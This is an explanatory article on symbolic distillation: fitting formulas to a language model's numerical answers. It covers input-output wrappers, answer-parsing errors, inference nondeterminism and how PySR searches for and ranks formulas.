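# Symbolic distillation of language models as black boxes

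## Black boxes, surrogates and symbolic distillation

Symbolic distillation replaces all or part of a trained machine-learning system with a formula or short program fitted to its outputs. Nobody can directly read the millions or billions of learned numbers in a neural network, but a person can read a formula, differentiate it and work out what it predicts for a new input. Researchers developed the idea on small classifiers and on networks trained on physics simulations. More recently, they have applied it to language models, the systems behind chatbots. They put numbers into a question, collect the model's numerical answers and use a search program to look for an expression that reproduces them.

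### What a query returns

A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary, such as a common word, a fragment of a rarer one, a punctuation mark or a few digits. Software splits the prompt into tokens and replaces each with its number in the vocabulary. The network then computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. A decoding rule picks one, the software appends it to the text, and the network runs again on the result. This repeats until the rule picks a token that marks the end of the reply. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same reply. Other rules draw at random according to the probabilities, so the reply can vary. With either kind of rule, the answer to "What is 193 + 374?" is a string of characters, which may include several sentences of working around the number.

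A black box is a system that an investigator can query but whose internals the investigator does not inspect. In *Demystifying Black-box Models with Symbolic Metamodels*, Alaa and van der Schaar (2019) describe it as a function $f$ that one can evaluate as $y = f(x)$ for any input $x$ while knowing nothing of the structure that produces $y$. For a language model, black-box access excludes both the weights, which are fixed by training, and the activations, which are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular prompt.

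An investigator can often observe only the inputs and outputs of a commercial language model. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, asked 15 models for probability estimates on prediction-market questions, exchanging text with ten of them through their providers' interfaces. The providers do not disclose the sizes of those ten models. Some providers also return the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These are much more informative than the text alone, since greedy decoding prints the same answer whether the top token had a probability of 51% or 99%. An investigator can also treat a model with public weights as a black box, because the term describes what the investigator looks at.

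### Surrogate, fidelity and mechanism

A surrogate is a simpler description fitted to imitate a system. Its fidelity is how closely its outputs match the system's on a stated set of inputs. Fidelity is distinct from the system's mechanism, which is the internal steps by which the system produces its output.

Two procedures for adding whole numbers can be input-output equivalent, meaning that they give the same output for every input, even if their internal steps differ. For example, one procedure works in columns from the right. For 193 + 374 it computes 3 + 4 = 7, then 9 + 7 = 16, writes 6 and carries 1, then computes 1 + 3 + 1 = 5, and returns 567. The other starts at 193 and adds one 374 times, which also gives 567. The formula $x_0 + x_1$ has perfect fidelity to both procedures, but it contains neither the carry nor the counting. An investigator could not tell from any list of correct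 sums which procedure had produced it, but might be able to tell from mistakes, because a dropped carry puts the answer out by ten or a hundred and a miscount probably puts it out by one or two.

Mistakes matter for another reason, which has to do with what the surrogate is fitted to. In distillation the target is the system's output, right or wrong. Suppose a model replies 467 to the sum above. The row that enters the data is (193, 374, 467), and a candidate formula that returns 567 incurs an error of 100 on that row. Written out for $N$ queries and a class $\mathcal{G}$ of allowed expressions, with squared error as the measure, the task is to find

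$$g^{*} = \arg\min_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \; \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \bigl( g(x_i) - f(x_i) \bigr)^2 .$$

This expression does not include the true answer. Alaa and van der Schaar use the same loss, with an integral over all inputs in place of the sum. Douven also fitted a formula without using the true answers, but at a later stage. A small neural network first combined the 15 models' estimates into one, and Douven then searched for a formula that matched that network's predictions. Douven used the actual outcomes of the questions only afterwards, to score the formula.

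A task that the model always gets right is therefore a poor subject for distillation. If the task is addition, the search would return ordinary addition, just as it would for a pocket calculator. When a task has a known right answer, a formula can reveal something specific to one model only through that model's wrong answers.

### From decision trees to force laws

The distinction between fidelity and accuracy is about thirty years old. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1996) presented TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree, a branching series of tests on the input that ends in a class. Many earlier extraction methods depended on a particular network architecture or training procedure. TREPAN only sends cases to the network and records the class assigned to each, so it can generate as many cases as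 it needs. In the published experiments, it considered at least 1,000 cases before choosing each test, and at each step it expanded the branch with the most potential to increase the tree's fidelity.

Craven and Shavlik reported accuracy (the share of test cases classified correctly) separately from fidelity (the share on which tree and network gave the same class), and the two can differ. One of their tasks was to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins. The network was right on 90.6% of test cases and the tree on 87.6%, but they gave the same class on only 85.7%. Because there are only two classes, it follows that both were wrong on about 3.8% of cases. The network was wrong on 9.4%, so the tree reproduced roughly two fifths of its mistakes. The tree is therefore a decent classifier of DNA but not much use as a description of where the network goes wrong.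 For congressional voting records, where fidelity was 95.9%, the same calculation shows that the tree reproduced more than four fifths of the network's mistakes.

Whether this counts as a failure depends on what the tree is for. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* draws on an older distinction between extracting rules to replace the network with a readable model, where accuracy is the right measure, and extracting them to understand the network itself, where fidelity is. Much of the literature does not keep these purposes separate, and a formula that improves on its network can appear to serve both.

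Trees of manageable size cannot match a complicated model everywhere, and one response was to approximate the model only near a single input. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME, which explains one prediction at a time. It makes many altered copies of the input (for a text, by deleting words), queries the model on each, and fits a linear formula with only a few non-zero weights, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The formula is meant to match the model near that input and may not match it elsewhere. One of their examples shows why it is useful to fit a model's output instead of the true labels. A classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out posts, but the local formula for one of its predictions gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from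 message headers and have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class.

Alaa and van der Schaar wanted a single formula, non-linear if necessary, for the whole input range. Their "symbolic metamodel" is built from Meijer G-functions, a family of integrals that reduce to familiar functions such as $e^{-x}$ or $\log(1+x)$ at particular parameter values. Because the parameters vary continuously, they can be fitted by gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment used to train neural networks. However, training may stop at values that don't give a familiar function. *Symbolic Metamodels for Interpreting Black-boxes Using Primitive Functions* (2023) argues that training is very unlikely in practice to reach interpretable parameters, and returns to evolving expression trees built from simple functions.

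In physics, meanwhile, researchers had begun fitting formulas to a network's internal computations. Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. Such a network computes a "message" for every pair of particles, adds up the messages that arrive at each particle, and derives the acceleration from the total. Forces combine the same way in Newtonian mechanics, so the messages might correspond to forces. In networks with 100 unconstrained message components, the true forces explained at most 3.6% of the variance in the leading components, across eight simulations. When training included a penalty that pushed most components towards zero, the figure rose to at least 97.7% in six of the eight, though it stayed under 1% in the two with electric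 charges. A search program could recover force laws from the messages where they were compact.

Cranmer and colleagues then applied the method to a dark-matter simulation with no known formula. The expression they extracted predicted unfamiliar data better than the network it came from. This is a good result for astrophysics, but it makes the formula a less faithful copy of the network, because their predictions must differ wherever the formula is more accurate.

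### Distilling a part and distilling the whole

Each of these projects needed its own code. *SymTorch* (Tan, Soubki and Cranmer, 2026) packages the procedure as a library for PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks. The user wraps either a component of a network or any function that takes numbers and returns numbers, passes sample inputs through it, and receives a list of formulas of increasing complexity. The kind of access the user needs depends on what they wrap.

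To distil a component, the library records the activations that enter and leave it, which requires the network's weights and the means to run it. Distilling components separately makes the search smaller. Cranmer and colleagues gave the example of a relationship that consists of one function nested in another, each with a billion candidate formulas. Searching for both together means considering $10^{18}$ combinations, while two separate searches consider two billion formulas in total. A successful formula can also replace the original component in the network.

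Tan and colleagues tried such a replacement in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model with public weights. Each of its 28 layers contains a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a block that takes 1,536 numbers for each token, expands them to 8,960 and reduces them to 1,536 again. No formula search can handle 1,536 variables, so they compressed the activations with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the data vary most. They kept 32 numbers for the input and 8 for the output, and fitted a separate formula to each of the 8.

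They measured the damage by the increase in perplexity on Wikipedia text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens that came next. Lower is better, and the intact model's 10.62 is about what an even guess among ten or eleven tokens would score. Compressing three MLPs but otherwise leaving them in place raised perplexity by 3.11. Replacing the compressed MLPs with formulas raised it by 3.14 in total, so the formulas accounted for about 1% of the increase and compression for the rest. Deleting the three MLPs raised it by 6.97. The version with formulas processed 8.3% more tokens per second than the intact model.

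In most layers, compression harms the model more than replacing the compressed MLP with formulas does. When Tan and colleagues modified the 28 layers one at a time, switching from the compressed MLP to formulas changed perplexity by less than 0.1 in 24 of them. Layer 1 was by far the largest exception, where compression alone added 4.8 to perplexity and compression with formulas added 1,982. They also replaced several layers together, starting with those that did the least harm individually, and perplexity increased as follows.

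| MLPs treated | Compression only | Compression and formulas | MLPs deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 4.27 | 3.42 | 4.56 |
| 10 | 58.73 | 19.72 | 40.82 |

With up to three layers replaced, the formulas and the compressed MLPs give about the same perplexity. But deleting those three layers does only moderately more harm, so the formulas had little behaviour to capture. With ten layers replaced, the formulas do far better than the compressed MLPs, which is useful to anyone who wants a faster model. But surrogates that copied the compressed MLPs perfectly would have matched their score of 58.73. Perplexity measures how well a replacement works, and a replacement can work well without being a close copy.

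SymTorch can also work without access to a network's internals. It accepts any callable function that maps a list of numbers to a list of numbers, including one that contains an entire language model. Tan and colleagues wrapped Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct in this way for four tasks: adding, multiplying, converting temperatures and counting the 1s in a short string. They could have recorded the model's activations, since its weights are public, but the method doesn't use activations. It would run unchanged on a model available only through a provider's interface.

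In such a case, the investigator distils the whole chain from input numbers to output number: the wording of the prompt, the model, the decoding rule, and the code that extracts the answer from the reply. Changing any of these can change the formula. The formula also covers only one narrow family of prompts, because the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of input variables. The four Llama tasks have between one and six input variables.

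## How a language model is turned into a function of numbers

A formula search works on a table of numbers, but a language model takes and returns text. A wrapper is the code that converts between the two. It turns the inputs into a prompt, runs the model and turns the reply back into a value. *LLM Learned Operations*, a notebook in the documentation of the SymTorch library, contains the complete wrapper for the four Llama tasks. This wrapper is short enough to follow line by line, and several of its lines affect what the fitted formulas mean.

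### From an array to a prompt and back

For addition, the wrapper receives an array with two columns and processes it row by row. For the row (972, 373), it inserts the numbers into a fixed template, which contains an instruction to return only the numeric answer in the format `$boxed$`, followed by the question "What is 972+373=?" The model generates a reply of at most 250 new tokens by greedy decoding. The wrapper's parser then searches the reply for a number, which the wrapper stores in an output array.

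For this sum, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote out three steps, the second of which contained "972 + 373 = 1445", and finished with 1445 in a box. The right answer is 1345, but the row for the search would be (972, 373, 1445).

Written as a composition, the function that the search approximates is

$$f(x) = \mathrm{parse}\bigl(\mathrm{decode}(\mathrm{prompt}(x))\bigr).$$

Here "prompt" maps numbers to text, "decode" maps text to text, and "parse" maps text to a number. The network's weights are used only in "decode", which also depends on the decoding rule and the token limit. A formula that fits the table approximates $f$, so it describes the template and the parser as well as the network.

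Small details of the code therefore affect $f$. The template truncates each input to a whole number, so $f(30.7) = f(30)$, and $f$ is flat between whole numbers even though a fitted formula usually isn't. The notebook also sends the sentence without the special tokens that mark the start of each turn in a chat model's training conversations. Without them, the model seems to treat the prompt as text to continue. For example, its reply to "What is 12+7=?" opens with a full stop on a line of its own. Adding the tokens would probably change some answers, and therefore the formula, without any change to the weights.

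### How a reply of 86 becomes 54

The parser tries seven text patterns in a fixed order and returns the first match of the first pattern that fits. A reply in the notebook shows how this can go wrong. When asked to convert 30 degrees Celsius to Fahrenheit, the model wrote the conversion formula, substituted 30, and simplified the result to 270/5 + 32, then to 54 + 32. It reached the correct answer, 86, but did not put it in a box. The table applies the patterns to this reply.

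| Order | What the pattern accepts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `$\boxed{...}$` | no match |
| 2 | `$boxed{...}$` | no match |
| 3 | `\boxed{...}` | no match |
| 4 | `boxed{...}` | no match |
| 5 | a number alone between dollar signs, such as `$86$` | no match |
| 6 | digits directly after an equals sign | 54 |
| 7 | digits after "Answer:" | not tried |

The fifth pattern fails because the model wrote `$F = 86$`, which has more than a number between the dollar signs. The sixth skips the first three equals signs, which precede fractions, and stops at the fourth, in "F = 54 + 32". The wrapper would therefore record 54 for a reply whose answer is 86.

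If every reply had this form, the parser would return roughly $\frac{9}{5}x$ at each temperature, and the search would find a formula without the 32. An investigator who saw only that formula might conclude that the model fails to add 32, although it added 32 every time. The investigator couldn't find the mistake from the table of numbers, because the row (30, 54) would look the same if the model had answered 54 and the parser had read it correctly.

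This is a risk, but it has not been shown to have affected the published data. The prompt in the fitted run misspells "degrees" as "degreees", unlike the one in the demonstration, and even a small change in a prompt can alter the reply. The notebook does not print the replies behind the fitted rows, so a reader can't check which pattern produced each number.

The same code has other weak points. The sixth pattern accepts no decimal point, so it reads "= 98.6" as 98. None of the last three patterns accepts a minus sign, though the notebook draws temperatures as low as −20 °C, which is −4 °F. The parser also deletes commas, which is right for "1,345" but makes a number with a decimal comma ten or more times too large. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a similar problem in a widely used multilingual mathematics test, whose extraction code assumes English number formats and can misread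 answers in French and German.

The choice of parser can greatly change the accuracy measured across a whole dataset. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) generated one set of replies from the model Qwen3-8B to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and scored the same replies with three extraction rules. Taking the last number in the reply gave 90.37% accuracy, and taking the number after a designated marker gave 87.87%. A looser rule, which looked for phrases such as "answer is" or for an equals sign, gave 54.59% because it sometimes picked up intermediate arithmetic, as the sixth pattern does in the temperature example. The last-number rule would return 86 for the temperature reply, but it would fail on a reply that ended by restating the question.

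Parsing comes last in Verma's design, so an investigator who saves the raw replies can check the parser by trying another one, without querying the model again. If two reasonable parsers lead to different formulas, at least one of the formulas is an artifact of its parser. Reading a sample of replies by hand is a better check. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) reports doing this for 500 replies, in which a parser with several fallback rules extracted an answer from 98.7% and had a false positive rate of 0.9%. False positives are the greater worry for distillation because a wrong number, unlike a failure to parse, looks like any other row in the data.

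### The written steps between question and answer

Each token of a reply takes one forward pass, which is one run of the network on the prompt and the reply so far. Once the model has written "54 + 32", both numbers are part of the input to later passes and only need to be added, so no single pass has to do the whole conversion from 30 to 86.

One evaluation of $f$ can therefore take 250 forward passes, and a table of 50 rows can take 12,500. The wrapper discards everything these passes produce except one number per row. Tan and colleagues say the Llama experiment aims to recover an analytic approximation of the computation that the model performs. With this wrapper, "the computation" has to mean the whole loop, including the intermediate steps the model writes out. A formula for $f$ describes the result of that loop rather than what the network computes in one pass, and it may not resemble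 any of the written steps.

An investigator who wants to study a single pass can build a different wrapper. For example, the prompt might end in "972+373=" and the output might be limited to a few tokens, so that the model has to give the answer first. That wrapper defines another function with the same weights, which probably makes more mistakes.

The token limit is also part of $f$. With a limit of 256 tokens, Verma found that Qwen3-8B reached the limit on 59.2% of the GSM8K problems and scored 51.55%. With 1,024 tokens, it reached the limit on 0.2% and scored 93.18%. Word problems need more working than a three-digit sum, so the notebook's limit of 250 may be enough for its tasks. For counting and temperature conversion, the notebook also retries with 500 tokens, but only if no pattern matches. A reply cut off in the middle of a calculation can still contain an equals sign followed by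 a number, and the parser then returns that number without a retry. The wrapper prints a message whenever it retries, and no such message appears in the output of the fitted runs. Every reply therefore yielded a number within 250 tokens, though some replies may still have been cut off.

### Prompt wording

Changing the prompt template changes the function, but the size of the change is harder to determine because studies of prompt wording usually measure accuracy, and their parsers introduce errors of their own. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompt templates for each benchmark. On one multiple-choice test, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across templates when they scored it by the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model judged whether the replies were correct, the standard deviation across templates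 fell from 28 percentage points to 0.5. On competition mathematics, where the automatic scoring recognised equivalent expressions, it was about as stable as the language model's judgements. They concluded that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from the scoring.

This is reassuring for anyone comparing average scores, but distillation depends on individual answers. Hua and colleagues also asked people to grade one model's answers to 50 of the mathematics questions under all 12 templates. For 68% of the questions, the answers were either all right or all wrong, and for the other 32%, correctness depended on the wording. Two templates can have the same average accuracy but produce mistakes on different inputs, and the mistakes are what a formula might reveal about the model. The judging method doesn't transfer directly either, because a judge returns "correct" or "incorrect"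 and a formula search needs the number.

If the prompt includes worked examples, their order can also change the model's answers. Verma gave Qwen3-8B the same five examples in five different orders, and its accuracy on 1,000 exam questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. A fitted formula should at least be published with the exact prompt. Refitting the formula with a reworded prompt would test whether it depends on the wording.

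### Sampling and averages

When the decoding rule draws tokens at random, a temperature setting controls how strongly it favours likely tokens. A temperature of zero corresponds to greedy decoding. Above zero, the same input can produce different answers, so the investigator has to choose which property of the distribution of answers to call $f(x)$.

Suppose a model answers 1345 on 60% of draws and 1445 on the other 40%. A search that minimises squared error fits the mean, 1385, which the model never gives as an answer. Using the most common answer, 1345, hides how often the model is wrong. Both choices are valid, but they lead to different formulas. The mean also takes many queries to estimate. The standard deviation of a single draw here is about 49, so an average of 25 draws still has a standard error of about 10, and reducing it to 1 would take about 2,400 draws for this one sum.

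Greedy decoding avoids the problem but loses information. It gives a single number per input, and that number may not be the most common answer under sampling, because choosing the most probable token at each step doesn't always lead to the most probable final answer.

### Why a service can vary at temperature zero

Even at temperature zero, commercial services often return different replies to the same prompt because computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For instance, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

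*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) attributes the changing order to the scheduling of parallel operations on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) argues that this explanation is incomplete, because repeating the same operation on the same data gives identical results even on a highly parallel chip. The order changes because a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the number of requests in the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. An individual customer can't see or control how busy the server is. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, because the seed controls only the random draws and not the arithmetic (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

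Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". After the team replaced the operations whose results depended on batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The disturbance is tiny, so it changes a token only when the top two candidates are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) compared 32,640 next-token choices by a small Qwen model, made first with each sequence run alone and then in batches of 32. Batching changed 62 choices (0.19%), all among the 4.3% of cases where the top two scores were closest. Running the sequences alone a second time changed none. If changes were independent, a 250-token reply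 would have about a 38% chance of containing at least one at this rate.

Many of these changes affect the wording but not the final number. Short arithmetic replies may also contain fewer near-ties than an essay about a physicist. The simplest check is to send some queries several times and count how often the extracted number changes. If it changes, the table contains noise that no formula should fit, though a flexible search may fit some of it.

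The notebook largely avoids this problem. It runs the model locally, sends one prompt at a time and turns on PyTorch's deterministic mode, so repeating the run on the same machine should give the same table, though another machine might give a different one. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the standard deviation of accuracy on a set of competition problems across these combinations was 1.92 percentage points in a common 16-bit number format and zero in a 32-bit format. For a model that writes long chains of reasoning, the standard deviation in the 16-bit format was 9.15 points. In a longer reply, a small difference has more chances to change a token, and the change then affects every later token.

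### Hidden reasoning and tools

Many current commercial models generate a long passage of reasoning before the visible reply, and providers often withhold that passage or return only a summary. The composition still holds, but "decode" now includes reasoning that the investigator can't read. In the temperature example, the investigator can find the parser's error by reading the saved reply. If a service returned only a wrong number, the investigator could not tell whether the model had made an arithmetic error, misread the question or run out of tokens.

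Hidden reasoning also counts toward the token limit. Verma ran Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on and a total limit of 256 tokens. The reasoning used all 256 tokens, the average length of the final answer was zero, and accuracy was 8.4%. Any numbers a parser extracted from such replies would come from unfinished reasoning. Many services let the user choose how much reasoning the model does, and that setting is part of $f$, just as the template is.

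Tools change the function more radically. In a tool call, the model writes a request, separate software such as a calculator or code interpreter carries it out, and the result goes back into the model's input. Tan and colleagues note that commercial systems rely on these calls to do arithmetic dependably. If a service sends 972 + 373 to a calculator, the wrapper records 1345 and the search finds $x_0 + x_1$. That formula describes $f$ correctly, but it mostly describes the calculator's behavior.

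An investigator should switch tools off where the interface allows it, and record the model version, the date and every setting. A provider can change the model behind a name or add instructions to the prompt. If this happens partway through the queries, the table will contain values from two different functions. Repeating a few of the first queries at the end would catch a large change, but not a small one.

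### Replies without a usable number

Sometimes a model refuses, gives two answers, or repeats a phrase until it reaches the limit. Small models also often ignore the requested format. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) asked 36 models to end with "Final answer:" followed by the answer, which they then tried to extract with text patterns. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama-3 model, extraction failed on 28.1% of GSM8K problems and 84.9% of a harder set. A larger model does not guarantee replies in the requested format. Extraction failed on 25.4% and 92.1% for the 70-billion-parameter version, but on only 2.0% and 34.5% for the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model.

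Benchmarks commonly handle unparsable replies in two ways, and both cause problems in distillation. *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) distinguishes wrong answers, failed extractions and failed requests, but counts all three as incorrect. A formula search needs a value instead of the label "incorrect", and any placeholder such as 0 or −1 would become a target to fit. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* excludes unparsable replies from its accuracy figures. An investigator can also exclude them, but the model may ramble or contradict itself mostly on difficult inputs, in which case excluding those rows would make $f$ look more orderly than it is.

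The notebook takes a third approach and stops with an error if no pattern matches the reply. In the two tasks with a retry, it stops only if the second attempt also fails. This guarantees a complete table, but it encourages the author to add permissive patterns until every reply yields a value. A better approach is to record in a separate yes-or-no column whether each reply contained a usable answer, report the share of failures, and check whether they cluster in part of the input range. The formula then describes $f$ only on the inputs where the reply contained a number.

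### Token probabilities as a richer output

If a service returns token probabilities, the output column can hold a quantity computed from them instead of the printed answer, such as the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two candidate answers. This quantity can change gradually as the input approaches the point where the model switches from one answer to the other, whereas the printed answer changes abruptly. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) similarly uses token probabilities to study variation between runs in finer detail than the generated text allows.

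The difficulty is that the answer comes after the working. If $w$ stands for a possible passage of working, the probability that the model gives the answer $a$ to the input $x$ is

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_{w} p(w \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, w).$$

The sum covers every passage the model could write, and there are too many to enumerate. A single reply provides only $p(a \mid x, w)$ for one passage, which may be close to 1 even when the model is very unsure of the answer, because the uncertainty arose earlier in the working. In the reply for 972 + 373, the mistake appears in the second step, and the later steps copy it. A high probability for 1445 in the box would show only that the model copies reliably. To estimate $p(a \mid x)$, the investigator has to sample many replies or use a prompt that leaves no room for working. If the tokenizer splits a number into several tokens, the probability of the number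 is the product of the tokens' successive probabilities.

Reading the probabilities at the wrong position can ruin the measurement. Verma tested a Qwen model on multiple-choice questions in four ways. Three gave scores between 75.2% and 77.2%. The fourth scored 21.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It compared the probabilities of the answer letters at the first position of a chat reply, where this model didn't reliably put a letter.

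### Which inputs to query, and how many

The search minimises an average over the queried inputs, so the choice of inputs determines where the formula has to be accurate. For both addition and multiplication, the notebook uses the same 50 pairs of whole numbers, drawn at random from 0 to 998. On average, about a fifth of pairs drawn this way contain a number with fewer than three digits, and the first pair in the array is 451 and 41, although Tan and colleagues describe the addition task as adding two three-digit numbers. If the model handles shorter numbers differently, the formula has to cover both cases.

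Fifty sums are a very small sample of the 998,001 possible ordered pairs. If the model makes a certain mistake on 2% of sums, the chance that 50 random sums include no example of it is $0.98^{50}$, or about 36%. If one example does appear, a search can fit that single row in many ways. For rare mistakes, it is better to choose queries deliberately, for example by taking equal numbers of sums with no carry, one carry and two carries, or by changing one digit at a time around a sum the model got wrong.

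Sampling is unnecessary when the input range is small enough to query in full. For counting, the notebook draws 25 strings of four binary digits, but only 16 such strings exist, and a random draw of 25 includes about 13 of them on average. With greedy decoding on one machine, a repeated query adds no information and only gives that string more weight in the average. Querying each string once would have covered the whole range with 16 calls instead of 25. For temperature, the notebook draws 50 values from the 220 whole numbers between −20 and 199, and querying all 220 would also have been feasible.

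An investigator can fit a formula to a small region when the full range is too large for a complete table and the model's behaviour is too irregular for one formula. Tan and colleagues include a method for this called SLIME, which extends LIME's local explanations from linear formulas to general ones. It fits a formula to the existing data points nearest a chosen input and to new points drawn at random around that input. The new points generally have fractional parts, which the Llama wrapper would truncate before querying the model. The table would then pair an input of 30.7 with the model's answer for 30, so the investigator should round the new points before querying the model and fitting the formula.

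## How symbolic regression finds and chooses a formula

Symbolic regression looks for a formula that fits the wrapper's table of inputs and outputs. In ordinary regression, the investigator picks the form of the formula, such as $ax + b$, and a program finds the constants. Symbolic regression searches for both at once. As in the distillation task defined earlier, it looks for the allowed expression with the lowest loss, which is the average error over the table. SymTorch uses an open-source program, PySR, for this search and mostly keeps its default settings. One of those defaults determined which addition formula Tan and colleagues published.

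### Expression trees and complexity

PySR stores a formula as an expression tree, with operators at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The tree for $x_0 + x_1$ has three nodes: the plus sign and the two variables. A formula's complexity is its number of nodes, but the user can make some operators count for more. SymTorch's default operators are addition, multiplication, the reciprocal $1/x$, sine and the exponential function. Sine and the exponential count as 3 each, and everything else counts as 1.

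Tan and colleagues reported this formula for Llama's addition:

$$x_0 + x_1\left(\frac{1}{x_0 - 70.16} + 1.07 - 0.00013\left(x_1 + \frac{1}{\sin x_1 + 0.80}\right)\right)$$

Its tree has 20 nodes, one of which is a sine, so its complexity is 22. PySR's default limit is 30.

The same function can be written as several different trees. During one search on the addition data, PySR listed $1.0399\,(0.89627\,x_1 + x_0)$ at complexity 7, and later $0.93206\,(x_1 + 1.1157\,x_0)$. Both expand to about $1.04x_0 + 0.93x_1$.

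### How PySR searches

PySR uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly copies formulas with random changes and favours the ones that fit better. By default, according to PySR's *API Reference*, it runs 31 populations of 27 expressions side by side. Each step starts with a tournament, in which PySR draws 15 expressions from one population and ranks them by fitness, a measure that combines loss and complexity. The fittest wins with a probability of 98.2%. Otherwise the next fittest has the same chance, and so on down the ranking. (Tan and colleagues describe tournaments of "usually two", which doesn't match the current default.)

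PySR then copies the winner and mutates the copy. With the default weights, about half of the mutations are rotations, which regroup part of the tree, for example turning $x_0(x_1 + 2)$ into $x_0x_1 + 2$. Another 29% add a node and 10% delete one. The rest mostly replace an operator or a variable, swap the two sides of an operation, or leave the copy unchanged. About 2.6% of the time, PySR instead performs a crossover, which swaps branches between two expressions. It can reject a change that makes the fitness worse.

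Random changes are a slow way to find a constant such as 70.16, so PySR also tunes the constants of some expressions directly. It holds the form fixed and uses BFGS, a standard method that follows the slope of the loss towards a minimum. It also simplifies expressions, such as by replacing $x + x + x$ with $3x$, but it has only a few such rules. In the SymTorch notebook's list of temperature formulas, for example, the formula at complexity 22 contains the separate constants 1.6465 and 0.0312, which add up to the single constant in the otherwise almost identical formula at complexity 20.

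By default, PySR penalizes expressions of a size that is already common, so that it keeps working on short and long formulas at once. It applies no fixed penalty for complexity. It also records the best expression found so far at each complexity. After every iteration, copies from this record replace about 6% of each population, which is one or two expressions out of 27. Direct migration from one population to another is much rarer.

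At the end, PySR drops from the record any expression that fits no better than a simpler one. The remaining list, called the Pareto front, is the main product of the search, and the "best" formula is one entry on it.

### Why the search can miss good formulas

The number of possible expressions grows very quickly as trees get larger and variables are added. A 15-node tree that uses only addition, multiplication, variables and constants has eight tips and seven operators. There are 429 ways to arrange the branches, $2^7$ ways to choose the operators and, with $d$ variables, $(d+1)^8$ ways to label the tips. That makes 14 million trees for one variable, 360 million for two and 317 billion for six. The notebook's addition search evaluated about 2.4 million expressions per second. At that speed, evaluating these trees would take 6 seconds for one variable, two and a half minutes for two and 37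 hours for six, not counting the time to tune constants. With two variables and 29 nodes, there are $6 \times 10^{17}$ trees, which would take about 8,000 years.

Many of these trees are duplicates that a cleverer method could skip, but no known method solves every symbolic regression problem in polynomial time. Virgolin and Pissis (2022, *Symbolic Regression is NP-hard*) proved that the problem is NP-hard, which other researchers had often asserted without proof. This means that a polynomial-time method for symbolic regression would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024, *Prove Symbolic Regression is NP-hard by Symbol Graph*) reached the same result by representing the space of expressions as a graph. Searching that graph for the best expression includes a tree-finding problem already known to be NP-hard. Both results concern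 the worst case. PySR easily finds $x_0 + x_1$, but it is not guaranteed to find longer formulas.

The notebook contains evidence of this in its printed results from two searches on the same 50 sums. At complexity 8, the second search found a formula with a loss of 5,540. The first search missed that formula, and even its best formula at complexity 9 had a loss of 7,932. At complexity 22, the first search did better, with a loss of 916 against 1,009. Neither search found the best formula at every complexity. The two formulas at complexity 22 also look quite different, since one takes the sine of $x_0$ and the other takes the sine of $x_1$.

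Removing unimportant inputs first can make the search easier, and PySR's documentation recommends it for tables with many columns. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Automated discovery of symbolic laws governing skill acquisition from naturally occurring data*, trained a neural network on records of people practising cognitive games, used it to rank the inputs by importance, and distilled it into formulas that use only the important ones. Arithmetic prompts with two inputs have none to remove, and the difficulty comes from the length of the formulas.

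### The score

PySR's score measures how much each additional unit of complexity improves the fit. For entry $j$ on the Pareto front, it is

$$\text{score}_j = -\frac{\log(\text{loss}_j / \text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j - \text{complexity}_{j-1}},$$

where $j-1$ is the next simpler entry. The table shows some of the 20 entries from the second addition search, which produced the published formula. Each score compares an entry with its predecessor on the full list.

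| Complexity | Formula | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1002.9$ | 152,241 | 0 |
| 3 | $x_0 + x_1$ | 8,858 | 1.422 |
| 7 | $1.04x_0 + 0.93x_1$ | 7,936 | 0.015 |
| 8 | $x_0 + x_1 + 1/(x_0 - 69.01)$ | 5,540 | 0.360 |
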